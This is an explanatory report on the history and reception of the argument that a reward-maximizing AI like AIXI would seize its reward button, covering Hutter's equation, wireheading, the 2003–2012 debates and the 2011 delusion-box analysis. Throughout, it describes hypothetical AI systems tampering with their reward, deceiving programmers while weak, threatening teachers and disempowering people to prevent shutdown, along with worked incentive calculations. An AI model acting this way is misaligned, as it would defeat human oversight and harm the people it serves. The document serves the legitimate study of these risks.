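# The argument that a reward-maximizing AI would seize its reward button: its history from AIXI to 2022 and its reception

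## What AIXI is and what the argument claims

The argument that a reward-maximizing AI would seize its reward button is a line of reasoning in AI safety research. It holds that a capable enough agent, built to maximize a reward signal, does best by taking control of the signal and disempowering anyone who could interfere. The reward signal is a number the agent receives at each step. The reward button stands for any physical means people use to send that number, and is pictured as a button they press when they are pleased with the agent's work.

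People first made the argument about AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. Nobody can build AIXI, because no computer can finish the calculation that defines it. It is useful in this debate because its definition is complete. A one-line equation specifies what AIXI maximizes, so people who disagree about its behaviour can argue over the equation instead of their intuitions about intelligent machines.

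### Actions, observations and rewards

AIXI belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by acting. *AIXIJS* (Aslanides, 2016), a master's thesis with a browser demonstration of AIXI and related agents, describes the standard set-up as a turn-based game between an agent and its environment. At each step the agent outputs an action. The environment then changes its state and returns a percept, which consists of an observation (such as a camera image) and a reward. In chess the reward might be +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 on every other move, so most moves bring no feedback. The agent must choose actions that maximize its total reward over its lifetime, which often means passing up a reward now for larger ones later.

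A reinforcement learner's actions affect what it sees next, and the only correction it gets is the reward. In the more familiar kind of machine learning, a system learns from a fixed set of examples, such as labeled pictures.

Designers also have to decide how much distant rewards count. They usually use a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward's value once for each step of delay. With a factor of 0.99, which Aslanides used, all rewards 459 or more steps away together carry less than 1% of the total weight. A factor closer to 1 makes the agent more far-sighted, which matters to the argument because seizing a button takes effort now and brings rewards later.

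In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2007) singles out one part of the input as reward because humans will eventually be the environment that the agent communicates with, and "we want to dictate what is good and what is wrong". People give the agent its purpose through the reward. The whole argument starts from the fact that this reward is also just one more input.

### The AIXI equation, term by term

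The simplest version of AIXI appears in a survey of the theory's first ten years, Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*. In cycle *k* the agent takes the action

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} \left[ r_k + \cdots + r_m \right] \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1..a_m)\,=\,o_1 r_1..o_m r_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

where *a*, *o* and *r* are actions, observations and rewards, and *m* is the last cycle of the agent's life, also called the horizon. The equation is easiest to read from the right.

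The last sum is the agent's model of the world. AIXI starts with no knowledge of its environment, so it considers every computer program *q* that might be the environment. *U* is a universal computer, a machine that can run any program. Given *q* and a list of actions, it produces a list of percepts. The sum includes only programs whose output reproduces the whole history so far, including rewards, and then continues with the imagined future the agent is evaluating. A program that gets even one past percept wrong is permanently excluded, and AIXI learns only through this elimination. Each surviving program has the weight $2^{-\ell(q)}$, where $\ell(q)$ is its length in bits. Every extra bit halves the weight, so simple explanations start with more weight than complicated ones, but every explanation that fits the history starts with some.

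The square bracket holds the quantity to maximize: the rewards from the present cycle to the horizon, added up.

The maxima and sums on the left describe how AIXI plans. Each sum averages over the percepts the environment might send, and each maximum picks the best action at a point where the agent has a choice. They alternate in chronological order because the agent will see the result of one action before it chooses the next. A chess program searches over its own moves and its opponent's replies in much the same way, but it plans against the opponent's best reply instead of averaging over the possible replies as AIXI does.

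A made-up case shows why the alternation matters. Suppose 100 cycles remain and exactly two programs fit the history, one of them two bits longer than the other. The shorter program has four times the weight, so the probabilities are 80% and 20%. The agent can pull one of two levers each cycle. Lever A gives a reward of 0.5 under both programs. Lever B, which the agent has never pulled, gives a reward of 1 under the longer program and nothing under the shorter. Pulling A throughout yields a total of 50, and pulling B throughout yields an expected 20. Pulling B once and then deciding yields an expected 59.6, from a 20% chance of 100 and an 80% chance of 49.5 (nothing in the first cycle, then 0.5 from lever A in each of the other 99). So the agent tries B first and learns from the resulting percept which program to discard.

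Suppose lever A is the work that people want done and lever B is the button they press to reward it. The figures in the calculation stay the same, because the equation has symbols for actions, percepts and program lengths, but none for the task, the people or their reasons for pressing the button. If they press it whenever the floor is clean, a program in which reward follows clean floors and a program in which reward follows the button both fit the history perfectly. Only their lengths distinguish them until a new percept fits one and not the other. Choosing a better thing to measure does not solve this problem, because the bracket would still contain the number that AIXI receives, not the thing that number was supposed to report.

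Hutter calls AIXI more a theory or formal definition than an algorithm. A real machine could compute better and better approximations of the right action, but it would have no way to confirm that it had found it. Researchers have still built scaled-down versions. By 2012 the most capable of them had learned tic-tac-toe, Pacman and a simplified form of poker by trial and error, without being given the rules.

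### The argument in five steps

1. The agent maximizes the reward signal. It chooses actions because it predicts that they will bring more reward, which makes it a *reward maximizer*, as opposed to a system that past rewards have merely shaped. AIXI is a reward maximizer by definition.
2. The signal has a physical source. Hutter's 2012 survey imagines a humanoid robot with an AIXI brain, whose reward combines things like its battery level with reward and punishment from a teacher. A battery gauge is an object in the world, and so are the teacher and the teacher's button. The robot's actions can affect all of them.
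3. Controlling the source yields more reward than the task does. People press the button only when they are satisfied. An agent that holds the button can have the highest possible reward at every step.
4. People would stop this if they could. They wanted the work done, and they have the off switch.
5. So the agent gains by removing their power to interfere. While they can still take back the button or cut the power, part of the agent's future reward is at risk, and an agent that adds up expected reward counts that risk as a loss.

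Aslanides built a small demonstration of the first half of the argument. A simplified relative of AIXI explores a maze on a grid, looking for a tile that dispenses reward. In the thesis's usual set-up, the dispenser gives a reward of 100 and each step carries a penalty of 1. In this version, another tile lets the agent alter its own sensors so that every later percept carries a reward of about 10<sup>16</sup>, the largest whole number that the programming language handles safely. The agent searches normally until that tile comes within its planning range of six moves, then goes straight there. Afterwards it does nothing useful, since every action now brings the same reward. It heads for the tile before ever visiting it, so its model of the maze must already include what the tile does. The demonstration doesn't show how a real agent would find that out. The maze also contains nobody who might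 object, so steps 4 and 5 never arise.

Later disputes concern different steps. Some critics reject step 1, denying that training produces agents that maximize reward, and experiments on language models bear on this question. People who want to remove the motive by design also focus on step 1. They would have the agent maximize something other than the reward it receives, such as a goal stated in terms of the world.

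Step 2 holds for any machine that could be built, but it fits AIXI awkwardly. As Aslanides points out, the formal model treats the agent as separate from its environment, while a real agent would be part of it. The formal analyses of 2011 addressed part of this gap with the delusion box, a device that lets an agent rewrite its own observations and rewards. The 2022 paper by Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne examines how an agent would come to believe that its reward depends on the button. Step 2 leads to step 3 only if the agent holds that belief. Hutter's own early doubt, about whether hacking the reward would benefit an agent over a long life, concerns step 3.

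Step 4 limits the argument to agents strong enough to expect an attempt on the button to succeed. If people could reliably stop the agent, an attempt would fail and lose it reward, so it would do better to keep working. People who accept the earlier steps disagree about step 5. Some expect an agent that controls the button to sit idle, and others expect it to go on securing its position indefinitely.

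### Where the word "wireheading" comes from

An agent is *wireheading* when it gets reward by acting on the process that delivers it instead of doing the task the reward was for. The word comes from science fiction. In Larry Niven's novella *Death by Ecstasy*, first published in a magazine in January 1969, a man is found dead in a locked apartment, apparently of starvation, with a device plugged into his head that sends current to the pleasure centre of his brain.

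Niven was drawing on real experiments with rats, which began with Olds and Milner's *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions* (1954). James Olds later described the discovery in *Pleasure Centers in the Brain*. At first, Olds controlled the stimulation. He pressed a hand switch for about half a second each time a rat with a wire in or near its hypothalamus, a region deep in the brain, entered a certain corner of an enclosure, and the rat kept coming back. Soon he could lead it to any corner that an independent observer chose by pressing the switch whenever it stepped in the right direction. The reward button was working as intended, because a person decided what counted as good and the animal learned it. Then Olds and Milner put rats in a small box where they could stimulate their own brains by pressing a large lever.

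*Self-Stimulation of the Brain* (Olds, 1958) reports that when the pedal delivered no current, a rat stepped on it about 25 times in the first hour, because it lay in front of the only opening in the box, and about five times an hour or less after that. With current at the most effective sites, rates went as high as 7,000 an hour. One rat kept up more than 2,000 an hour for 26 hours, slept, and started again at the same rate. Rats also crossed a grid that shocked their feet to reach the pedal, and they put up with more pain for it than rats that had gone a day without food would bear for a meal. *Pleasure Centers in the Brain* describes a later experiment in which rats had 45 minutes a day to eat. When offered brain stimulation in the same box, they gave up food almost entirely and would have starved if the experimenter had not stepped in.

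The popular image of the rat that never stops pressing fits only some electrode sites. Olds reports that an animal with its electrode in the septal area, the region named in the title of the 1954 paper, pressed about 1,000 times a day whether it had one hour to press or the whole day.

As an analogy for AI, the rats fit step 3 well, because they chose the signal over food once they could reach the lever. But they fit the last two steps badly. They would have let themselves starve, and these accounts don't mention them trying to keep the experimenters away from the switch. An agent that maximizes its total reward over a long horizon would count an early death as an enormous loss, so it has a reason to care who can cut off its reward.

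The technical literature also uses two related terms. *Reward tampering* is the later name for interfering with the reward function, its inputs or its output. *Reward hacking* is the broader term for scoring well on a flawed measure without doing what the designers intended, as when a cleaning robot hides the dirt.

### Timeline, 2000 to 2022

- 2000: Marcus Hutter, *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, introduces AIXI.
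- 2003: Posts to mailing lists warn that AIXI would seize control of its reward.
- 2005: Hutter's book *Universal Artificial Intelligence* sets out the full theory.
- 2007: Hutter's *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, a report dated January 2003, appears as a gentler introduction.
- 2008: Steve Omohundro, *The Basic AI Drives*, discusses wireheading in self-improving systems.
- 2011: Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau, *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, introduce the delusion box.
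- 2011: Orseau and Ring, *Self-Modification and Mortality in Artificial Agents*, study agents that can change their own code.
- 2011: Daniel Dewey, *Learning What to Value*, argues for agents that learn what to value in place of reward maximizers.
- 2012: Hutter's survey lists hacking the reward system and threatening the teacher among the questions about an AIXI robot.
- 2012: Bill Hibbard, *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposes goals defined on the agent's model of the world.
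- 2014: Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* brings the argument to a wide readership.
- 2016: Tom Everitt and Hutter, *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, propose a design without the incentive.
- 2016: Aslanides releases the browser demonstration.
- 2019: Stuart Russell's book *Human Compatible* takes up wireheading for general readers.
- 2019: Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse the incentives with causal diagrams.
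- 2022: Alex Turner, *Reward is not the optimization target*, disputes that training produces reward maximizers.
- 2022: Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, publish the peer-reviewed version of the argument.

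## The first warnings about AIXI and Hutter's doubts, 2003 to 2012

Most of the early argument about AIXI took place in emails and blog comments. In 2003 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (a nonprofit that worked on the dangers of superhuman AI), offered to show that a plausible training plan would end with AIXI wiping out humanity. Hutter discussed a related danger in his 2005 book and thought AIXI would probably resist part of the temptation. In 2012 Yudkowsky wrote that Hutter had come to accept the takeover conclusion, but Hutter denied that he had.

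### A training plan tried on AIXI

Yudkowsky made the offer to Ben Goertzel on a mailing list about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. Goertzel, who was building an AGI system called Novamente, expected to learn how to give an AI good morals by raising a young one, rewarding the right behaviour and seeing what happened. He wasn't certain this would be enough, and he allowed that experiments might show the need for a systematic theory.

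Yudkowsky replied that experiments might never reveal the problem, because some mistakes produce exactly the behaviour the programmer hopes to see until the AI is too powerful to correct. His example was a programmer who believes that morality rests on rational self-interest and that AIs improve slowly. The programmer builds a completely selfish AI, tells it that cooperation is in its interest, and punishes it when it doesn't cooperate. While the AI is weak, cooperating does serve its interests, so it behaves well.

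Later in Yudkowsky's story, the AI works out that it would gain more by turning people into computing hardware than by trading with them, and that it is improving much faster than the programmer thinks. By now it also understands deception, because explaining why selfish agents cooperate requires explaining what they are guarding against. So it gives the programmer a made-up theory about a rich future of trade between humans and AIs. Then it offers to design a better antibiotic if it may experiment with protein synthesis. A year later, it has turned the whole solar system into computing hardware.

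He brought AIXI into the discussion because it was fully specified, so nobody could answer an objection by promising to add another part, as the inventors of informal designs did. He asked whether Goertzel would accept that he wasn't yet ready to build a superhuman AI if shown that his own strategy, practised on AIXI, "would wipe out the human species" and that he had failed to spot this.

Goertzel declined the test. He said he hadn't thought very hard about AIXI and had to leave for a meeting about funding. He added that what he missed in a few spare moments was weak evidence of what his team would miss in a system they knew far better. Yudkowsky answered that anyone who couldn't spot the deadly structure in AIXI wouldn't know how to create a safe structure in Novamente.

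This is a clear warning that AIXI could kill everyone after a long period of apparent good behaviour. But Yudkowsky doesn't explain in the message how this would happen. He never mentions a reward button or channel, and the selfish AI in his story seeks raw material for computers. As in the later argument, the AI cooperates for as long as cooperation is its best option.

The thread also contains a separate criticism of AIXI. Yudkowsky said he had found a task that people can do easily but that AIXI-tl, a version of AIXI limited to programs of a certain length and running time, can't do. The AI researcher Shane Legg guessed that it involved judging mathematical statements of the kind Gödel used to show that some truths have no proof within a given system. Yudkowsky said it didn't, and that AIXI-tl would probably beat humans at that. He also told Legg that the task was not about "Friendliness",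 his word for AI safety. Commenters on the discussion site LessWrong later said his point was about the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither does. They said AIXI would betray an exact copy of itself because it wouldn't recognise that the copy was bound to make the same choice.

Hutter's website has a page of excerpts from the same list, *AGI Mail-archiv (excerpt on AIXI)*. They discuss the definition of intelligence and whether anything like AIXI could run in a reasonable time. The first is from a message Goertzel posted in November 2002, before the dispute. None of them mentions seizing rewards. This suggests that the wording about the reward button came later, although another message in such a long thread could well contain a version of it. Yudkowsky may not have been the first to raise the problem. A LessWrong commenter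 recalled years later having put the argument to Hutter in 2002 and getting no response.

### Hibbard's smiling faces

Yudkowsky came closer to the takeover argument in May 2003, in an exchange with Bill Hibbard, a scientist at the University of Wisconsin. The exchange began with *SIAI critique*, in which Hibbard attacked the Singularity Institute's guidelines for safe AI. He thought their key terms were too loose and that companies and governments would define them to suit themselves.

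Hibbard's alternative was to put safety into the AI's values, meaning whatever it learns to seek or avoid through reinforcement. In *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* (2003), he proposed starting with "simple measures of human happiness". He expected the AI's values to develop from there into a concern for people's long-term happiness, just as a baby's love for its mother starts from warmth, milk and smiles and becomes much richer as the baby learns about her. He also wanted democratic governments to regulate AI, since companies would otherwise teach their AIs to value profit and armies would teach theirs to value victory.

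Yudkowsky (2003), in an earlier message with the same title, worried less that people would choose bad values than that they would choose good ones and define them wrongly. He admitted that his own theory was incomplete and called it alarming that he didn't have the full specification. Later that month he discussed Hibbard's measure of happiness, in which a system trained by experts on human behaviour would judge happiness from facial expressions, voices and body language.

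Yudkowsky wrote that an AI could satisfy that measure with "euphoride", apparently a drug that keeps people blissful, or with "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins". He wrote that the design would seem to work as long as the AI couldn't replace people with mannequins, or as long as it "calculates it cannot win such a battle once begun". Hibbard quoted this the next day and began his reply by saying that the essence of intelligence is a model of the world for predicting long-term effects.

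Yudkowsky's reply to Hibbard contains most of the takeover argument. The AI pursues a measured quantity, finds an easier way to raise it than the one its builders intended, and holds back until it expects to win. The reply differs from the reward-button version mainly in the role people play. In the reward-button version, the person who presses the button is in the way once the agent can press it itself. In Hibbard's scheme, people's faces are the input to the measure, so replacing them raises the score directly.

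The two men argued about it again in 2006. In a draft book chapter, Yudkowsky used Hibbard's proposal as an example of technical failure and asked whether a powerful AI of this kind would fill the galaxy with "tiny molecular pictures of smiley-faces". Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, called the example contradictory because it needs an AI clever enough to control a galaxy but too stupid to tell a tiny smiley from a human face. He added that reinforcement learning is only a framework for separating an AI's motives from its means, so a weakness in one kind of neural network doesn't count against the framework.

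Yudkowsky (2006), in *Re: Two draft papers*, said that plenty of AI researchers had made similar mistakes, and that he had picked Hibbard because Hibbard had published his. He also thought the problem applied generally to reinforcement and to learning from labelled examples, though people could always claim that some other algorithm avoided it, without saying how. Hibbard replied that Yudkowsky was "not demonstrating a general problem", only picking examples that failed for trivial reasons.

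He suggested a harder test, asking what would go wrong if an AI recognised people and their emotions as accurately as any human does, and kept relearning how as people changed. The AI would count the dead as maximally unhappy, so it would have no motive to kill unhappy people. It would also average happiness, so it would gain nothing from simply increasing the number of people.

Hibbard had a fair point about the smileys, but being able to recognise a fake doesn't give an AI a reason to reject it. An AI may know that a mannequin isn't a person and build mannequins anyway, if its reward comes from an old, crude face detector. His harder test avoids this by tying the reward to the AI's best current judgment of who is a person and how they feel. That would prevent the mannequins but does less about euphoride, because drugged people are real people and their smiles are real. Hibbard had to hope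 that the AI would learn to prefer long-term happiness of a kind people would endorse, and his argument with Yudkowsky was largely about whether anyone could count on that.

Neither man had persuaded the other when Yudkowsky returned to the exchange in his later post *Magical Categories* and quoted Hibbard's assurance that such an AI "will certainly not be fooled".

### Hutter's drug analogy

Hutter gave his own view on pages 238 and 239 of his 2005 book, while discussing robots that have to look after themselves. The same passage is in his *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, a report dated January 2003. The version in circulation cites the book, however, so it is hard to say whether Hutter wrote the passage before or after Yudkowsky's emails.

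Hutter first considers an agent with human teachers. If it is sufficiently intelligent, it may increase its reward by manipulating them psychologically "or by threatening them". He calls this a general sociological problem that successful AI will cause, not one specific to AIXI, since any intelligence superior to ours could manipulate us.

Then he considers an agent with no people to manipulate, such as one whose rewards serve its survival. This agent may "directly hack into its reward feedback". But hacking is unlikely to improve its long-term survival, so he thinks AIXI will probably not do it, just as most people avoid hard drugs because of the catastrophic long-term consequences.

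Hutter's reassurance covers only the second case, though people often cite it as his reason for doubting the takeover argument. Where humans give the reward, which is the case people were worried about, he says that the agent may manipulate or threaten them, and he offers no reason to expect restraint. A LessWrong commenter later suggested rewording his remark to say that pure reinforcement learners will cause this problem and that it "illustrates why we should not build them".

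Even in the second case the analogy is shaky. For example, a robot might run for 1,000 cycles and receive its battery reading, from 0 to 1, as its reward each cycle (the figures are invented). If it works normally and recharges when it needs to, the reading averages 0.7 and its total reward is 700. If it fixes the gauge at 1 and stops charging, the battery dies after 50 cycles and the total is 50. Hutter would be right that a far-sighted robot leaves the gauge alone if those were its only options. But it can also fix the gauge at 1 and keep the battery charged, for a total of 1,000, so a concern for survival rules out only careless hacking.

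People usually can't manage that with heroin, because the drug damages the body and the judgment they need to look after themselves. Whether tampering with a reward signal damages an AI in the same way depends on the AI's design. If the battery reading is also the robot's only signal to recharge, rigging the gauge is dangerous, and the robot would first need another way to check the battery.

People also turn down heroin for a reason that AIXI lacks. They judge the addict's life by what they care about today, perhaps their children or their work. In a 2009 blog post, Goertzel described reward-seeking as planning for a future that, "in the future, you will consider to be good", and he now criticised it as prone to wireheading. Tim Tyler's *Ben G on reinforcement-learning and the wirehead problem* (2009) disagreed with parts of the post but accepted that reinforcement learners would wirehead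 *if* one defined them that way. AIXI fits that definition because its equation adds up future rewards as they arrive, so it assigns a high value in advance to a future full of hacked rewards.

Tyler, who made essays and videos about machine intelligence, had another reply in *The Wirehead Problem*. Tyler points out that a wirehead doesn't necessarily sit still in bliss, because it may have to work to keep the bliss coming. Heroin addicts need money for the next dose, and some turn to crime and violence to get it. So even if AIXI did resemble a drug user, the people around it wouldn't necessarily be safe.

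Tyler also compares wireheads to bank robbers and counterfeiters, who go straight for the money that society uses to reward productive work. They remain a minority partly because the police watch for them. (Police would be less of a check on an AI stronger than they are.) In a LessWrong comment, he wrote that AIXI would be inclined to take control of its own reward function and "make sure nobody got in the way". In the essay, though, he treats the matter as unsettled, saying that there is little experimental evidence on wireheading in machines and no rigorous proof that a self-modifying system would keep its goals stable.

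Hutter's argument has a problem beyond its choice of analogy. He expected restraint because AIXI cares about its long-term survival, and how much it cares depends on its horizon. Hutter wasn't sure whether the exact horizon mattered much, as long as it was large, and he gave $2^{2^{16}}$ cycles as an example, a number with 19,729 digits. An agent with that horizon would lose nearly everything if it ran its battery flat next week, or if somebody switched it off then. Its concern for survival would therefore keep it from a self-destructive hack, but would also give it a reason to disempower people who might interfere, as in step 5 of the takeover argument.

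In the discussion after a talk at the AGI-10 conference in 2010, Hutter said he could prove for some cases, but not all, that AIXI wouldn't wirehead, according to a LessWrong comment that linked to the video. The comment gives no details of the proof.

### The brick on the button

By early 2011 LessWrong commenters were treating the flaws of AIXI as common knowledge, and one of them looked for a detailed critique that Yudkowsky had supposedly written. Other users pointed to the 2003 mailing-list thread, but the commenter had been thinking of a recent talk in which the speaker said that AIXI gets rid of all the humans and then "gets a brick, and puts it on the reward button".

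The speaker turned out to be Roko, a LessWrong contributor, not Yudkowsky. The line includes both parts of the takeover argument, removing the people and permanently controlling the signal. So the scenario was circulating in this form more than a year before Yudkowsky attributed something similar to Hutter. The misattribution also shows how readily people credited Yudkowsky with vivid statements about AIXI.

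### "I never said that"

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published a criticism of the Singularity Institute. He asked, among other things, why people couldn't build AI as a tool that gives advice instead of an agent that acts. In his "Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'", Yudkowsky complained that AI researchers rarely describe their designs precisely enough for anyone to see the danger. He wrote that Hutter was a rare exception, because Hutter had specified AIXI clearly enough to realise, after talking with people at the institute, that it would "kill off its users and seize control of its reward button".

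A LessWrong user who knew Hutter slightly thought this did not sound like him. The user first asked Carl Shulman, a researcher at the institute, for the source of a related claim. Shulman had written in another comment that Yudkowsky came up with the informal argument that AIXI would accept a delusion box, and that the argument had "convinced the AIXI originators". Shulman recalled overhearing part of a conversation at the Singularity Summit, the institute's conference, a few years earlier. He remembered "pushback followed later by agreement", and added that the pushback might have been an initial misunderstanding. But he remembered Yudkowsky talking to Jürgen Schmidhuber, the computer scientist in whose Swiss research group Hutter had developed AIXI.

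The user then wrote to Hutter, who replied that he had no time for blog discussions but knew that the quotation was going around. "I never said that," he wrote. "These are mainly open questions." He recommended his paper *Can Intelligence Explode?* and gave the user permission to correct the record.

Before posting anything, the user wrote to Yudkowsky to ask how to proceed. Yudkowsky said the denial should be public and that the user could quote him too. His main explanation for the denial was that Hutter tended to "unconvince himself of things and require reconvincing", and that people generally believe they have always held their present opinions. He also acknowledged that he might have misremembered and then given Shulman a false memory. He suggested that he and Hutter start over with a recorded conversation.

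The user published all this with a correction. Yudkowsky had answered thinking that Shulman remembered a talk with Hutter, but Shulman had been talking about Schmidhuber, so the remark about a false memory no longer applied.

The correction also removes Shulman, the only other witness, so the claim about Hutter rests on Yudkowsky's memory of conversations that he didn't date. Hutter could have talked to people from the institute at the 2009 Singularity Summit, where he spoke. The New Atlantis, a magazine that covered the event live, reported his view that a formal theory of intelligence could help determine whether superintelligent machines would be benevolent or would want to assimilate everyone, like the Borg in *Star Trek*. This suggests that he still regarded the question as open, at least in public.

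Yudkowsky's account included one checkable detail, his recollection that Hutter had responded to the concern by inventing an "Azathoth Equation", a variant of AIXI with extremely steep discounting. Such an agent would stay in its box and press its button as long as it didn't expect anyone to disturb it in the next five seconds. Yudkowsky said he would be surprised if Hutter didn't remember the equation.

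The idea itself makes sense. Suppose an agent controls its button, gets a reward of 1 every second, and has a discount factor of 0.1 per second. If someone is going to switch it off in five seconds, the loss is worth about a hundred-thousandth of one press now, so the agent has no reason to stop pressing in order to resist. With a factor of 0.99, the same loss is worth about 95 presses, which gives it a strong reason to resist. But a factor of 0.1 also makes the agent useless for nearly any real job, because it ignores rewards more than a few seconds away.

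Nobody produced the equation during the exchange. If Hutter did write it, it would show that he took the danger seriously enough to look for a way round it, which is less than Yudkowsky had attributed to him. It would also suggest that the subject had come up, but Hutter hadn't denied that. He denied only that he had ever *said* AIXI would kill its users. Yudkowsky had written that Hutter *realised* it, which he could have done without saying it in those words.

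Hutter's published statements are consistent with each other, but they don't settle what he said in private. In the book, he says AIXI "probably" resists hacking its reward where there are no people to manipulate. In 2010, by the LessWrong account, he had a proof for only some cases. His 2012 survey still lists both dangers as questions. None of these suggests that he had either accepted takeover as a settled conclusion or dismissed it. He may have changed his mind in private and then changed it back, as Yudkowsky suggested. The evidence would also fit a misunderstanding, in which Hutter granted that takeover was possible and Yudkowsky took him to mean that it would happen.

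Shulman was also careful about the state of the argument, writing in the same period that nobody had proved what a real-world version of AIXI would do. He said that other researchers had presented the first formal results on the delusion box in 2011, and he called those results trivial.

The paper Hutter recommended, *Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012), also shows that his doubts about the reward argument didn't make him an optimist about superintelligence. In it, he considers a virtual society of intelligent software that keeps designing better versions of itself, and asks what outsiders would see. If the society turns a fixed amount of matter into ever more efficient computers, its affairs soon become too fast for outsiders to follow, and may eventually look to them like random noise. He finds this case interesting and doesn't describe it as a threat.

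If the society instead expands by turning more and more matter into computers, people have to compete for resources with minds superior to their own, and probably their only option is to flee. Hutter expects fleeing to work for a while, until the expansion becomes too fast to escape, "ending or converting the outsiders' existence". In this scenario, people lose because the machines compete with them for matter, not because anyone tries to seize a reward button. That is closer to the selfish AI in Yudkowsky's 2003 email than to the claim that Hutter was denying.

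## The formal analyses of 2011

Two papers at a 2011 conference on artificial general intelligence put parts of this informal argument into equations. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau asked which kinds of ideal agent would deceive themselves if they could. Ring worked at the Swiss institute where Hutter had developed AIXI, and Orseau taught at AgroParisTech in Paris. They won the conference's theory prize for this paper and a companion to it. Daniel Dewey, writing for the Singularity Institute, asked what people should build instead of a reward maximizer.

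### Replacing reward with any goal

Ring and Orseau keep AIXI's way of learning and planning, but they allow the agent to have any goal. A history *h* is the list of the agent's actions and observations so far. A utility function *u* gives each history a score, and a horizon function *w* fixes how much each future step counts. At time *t*, the agent picks the action *a* with the highest value, where

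$$v_t(ha) = \sum_{o} \rho(o \mid ha)\, v_t(hao), \qquad v_t(h) = w(t,|h|)\,u(h) + \max_{a} v_t(ha)$$

Here ρ is the probability that the agent assigns to each observation *o* that might follow an action. Averages and maxima alternate as they do in the AIXI equation. Setting *u* to the latest reward and weighting each program by its length gives AIXI again.

### The delusion box

The delusion box stands for any mechanism that lets an agent change its inputs before they reach it. A robot might tape a photograph over its camera, for example, or reprogram the hardware that issues its rewards. Ring and Orseau model this by splitting the world into an inner environment, where everything ordinary happens, and a box between that environment and the agent. The inner environment sends out an observation $o^e_t$, the box applies a function $d_t$ to it, and the agent receives

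$$o_t = d_t(o^e_t)$$

Each of the agent's actions has two parts: the function, which it writes as a program for the box, and an ordinary action for the inner environment. At first, the box passes everything through unchanged.

The agent doesn't know at first that its actions have two parts. Ring and Orseau assume that it has already explored and now assigns as high a probability to there being a box as the argument needs. They also assume that the inner environment can't read the box's program, so any people in that environment can see the agent's ordinary actions but not what it has done to its inputs.

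Ring and Orseau then compare four agents that differ only in *u* and *w*. One of them, which they call the "reinforcement-learning agent" and this report calls the reward-seeker, maximizes reward by definition.

| Agent | Utility at each step | Steps that count | Uses the box? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reward-seeker | The reward in its latest observation | The next *m* steps, all equally | Yes |
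| Goal-seeker | 1 when its observations show that it has reached its goal (which can happen only once), otherwise 0 | All, but each step of delay halves the value | Yes |
| Prediction-seeker | 1 if it predicts its next observation correctly, otherwise 0 | The next *m* steps, all equally | Yes |
| Knowledge-seeker | Minus the total weight of the programs that still fit its history | Only the one *m* steps ahead | Not consistently |

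### A task that pays 0.6 and a box that pays 1

Suppose the reward-seeker receives an average reward of 0.6 per step from the honest task, and the largest possible reward is 1. Over 100 steps, it would get 60 from the task, or 100 if it programmed the box to report a reward of 1 every time, so an agent that is sure the box will work will use it.

An agent that is less sure has to weigh the chance that no box exists. Let *P* be its probability that there is one. Ring and Orseau compare the worst case for trying the box with the best case for working. At worst, trying the box pays 1 if it exists and nothing if it doesn't, for an average of *P*. At best, working pays 0.6 if the box exists and 1 if it doesn't. The agent is certain to prefer the box when

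$$P > 0.6P + (1 - P), \quad\text{that is, when}\quad P > \frac{1}{2 - 0.6} \approx 0.71$$

With *P* at 0.8, for example, trying the box is worth at least 0.8 a step and working at most 0.68. For a task with an average reward of $\bar{r}$, the threshold for *P* is $1/(2-\bar{r})$. A higher average reward raises the threshold, which is about 99% for a task that gives 0.99 a step. Only a task that always gives the maximum reward completely removes the incentive to try the box.

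A probability of 71% guarantees that the agent switches, but it may well switch at a lower one. If the task gives a reward of 0.6 whether or not a box exists, and a failed attempt gives none, the agent switches at 60%. If a failed attempt doesn't reduce the agent's reward, any probability above zero is enough, because the agent can carry on with the task while it tries.

The goal-seeker can need far less confidence because it discounts delay steeply. Suppose it would take 3 steps to fake the observations that signal success and 10 steps to actually succeed. By Ring and Orseau's formula, it uses the box once *P* exceeds $2^{3-10}$, or about 0.8%. They define its goal only in terms of observations, so convincing fake observations satisfy the goal as fully as real ones.

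The prediction-seeker uses the box to make its observations predictable. A predictor of this kind makes roughly $-\log_2 \rho(q)$ mistakes while learning an environment *q*, or about 1,000 if the environment has a weight of $2^{-1000}$. Once most of the weight lies on programs that contain a box, the agent can set the box to produce a simple sequence and stop making mistakes.

These results imply that Hutter's comparison of reward hacking with hard drugs fits the reward-seeker, the agent at the centre of the takeover argument, less well than it fits the goal-seeker and the prediction-seeker. Ring and Orseau point out that the reward-seeker can overwrite the reward and leave the rest of each observation alone, so unlike a human drug user, it can still reason and perceive the world. The goal-seeker and the prediction-seeker have to replace what they see, which blinds them, and Ring and Orseau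 think they resemble human users more closely.

### Why the knowledge-seeker mostly leaves the box alone

The knowledge-seeker tries to rule out as many explanations of its history as possible. Its utility is −ρ(*h*), where ρ(*h*) is the combined weight of the programs still consistent with its history *h*, so its utility rises as it rules out programs.

Suppose, using invented figures, that the programs that contain a box have a combined weight of 0.5 and the true environment has a weight of 0.001. If the agent writes its own inputs, every program that contains a box predicts those inputs correctly, so none of them is eliminated and the utility can never rise above −0.5. If the agent looks at the inner environment instead, it can eliminate false programs and raise the utility towards −0.001.

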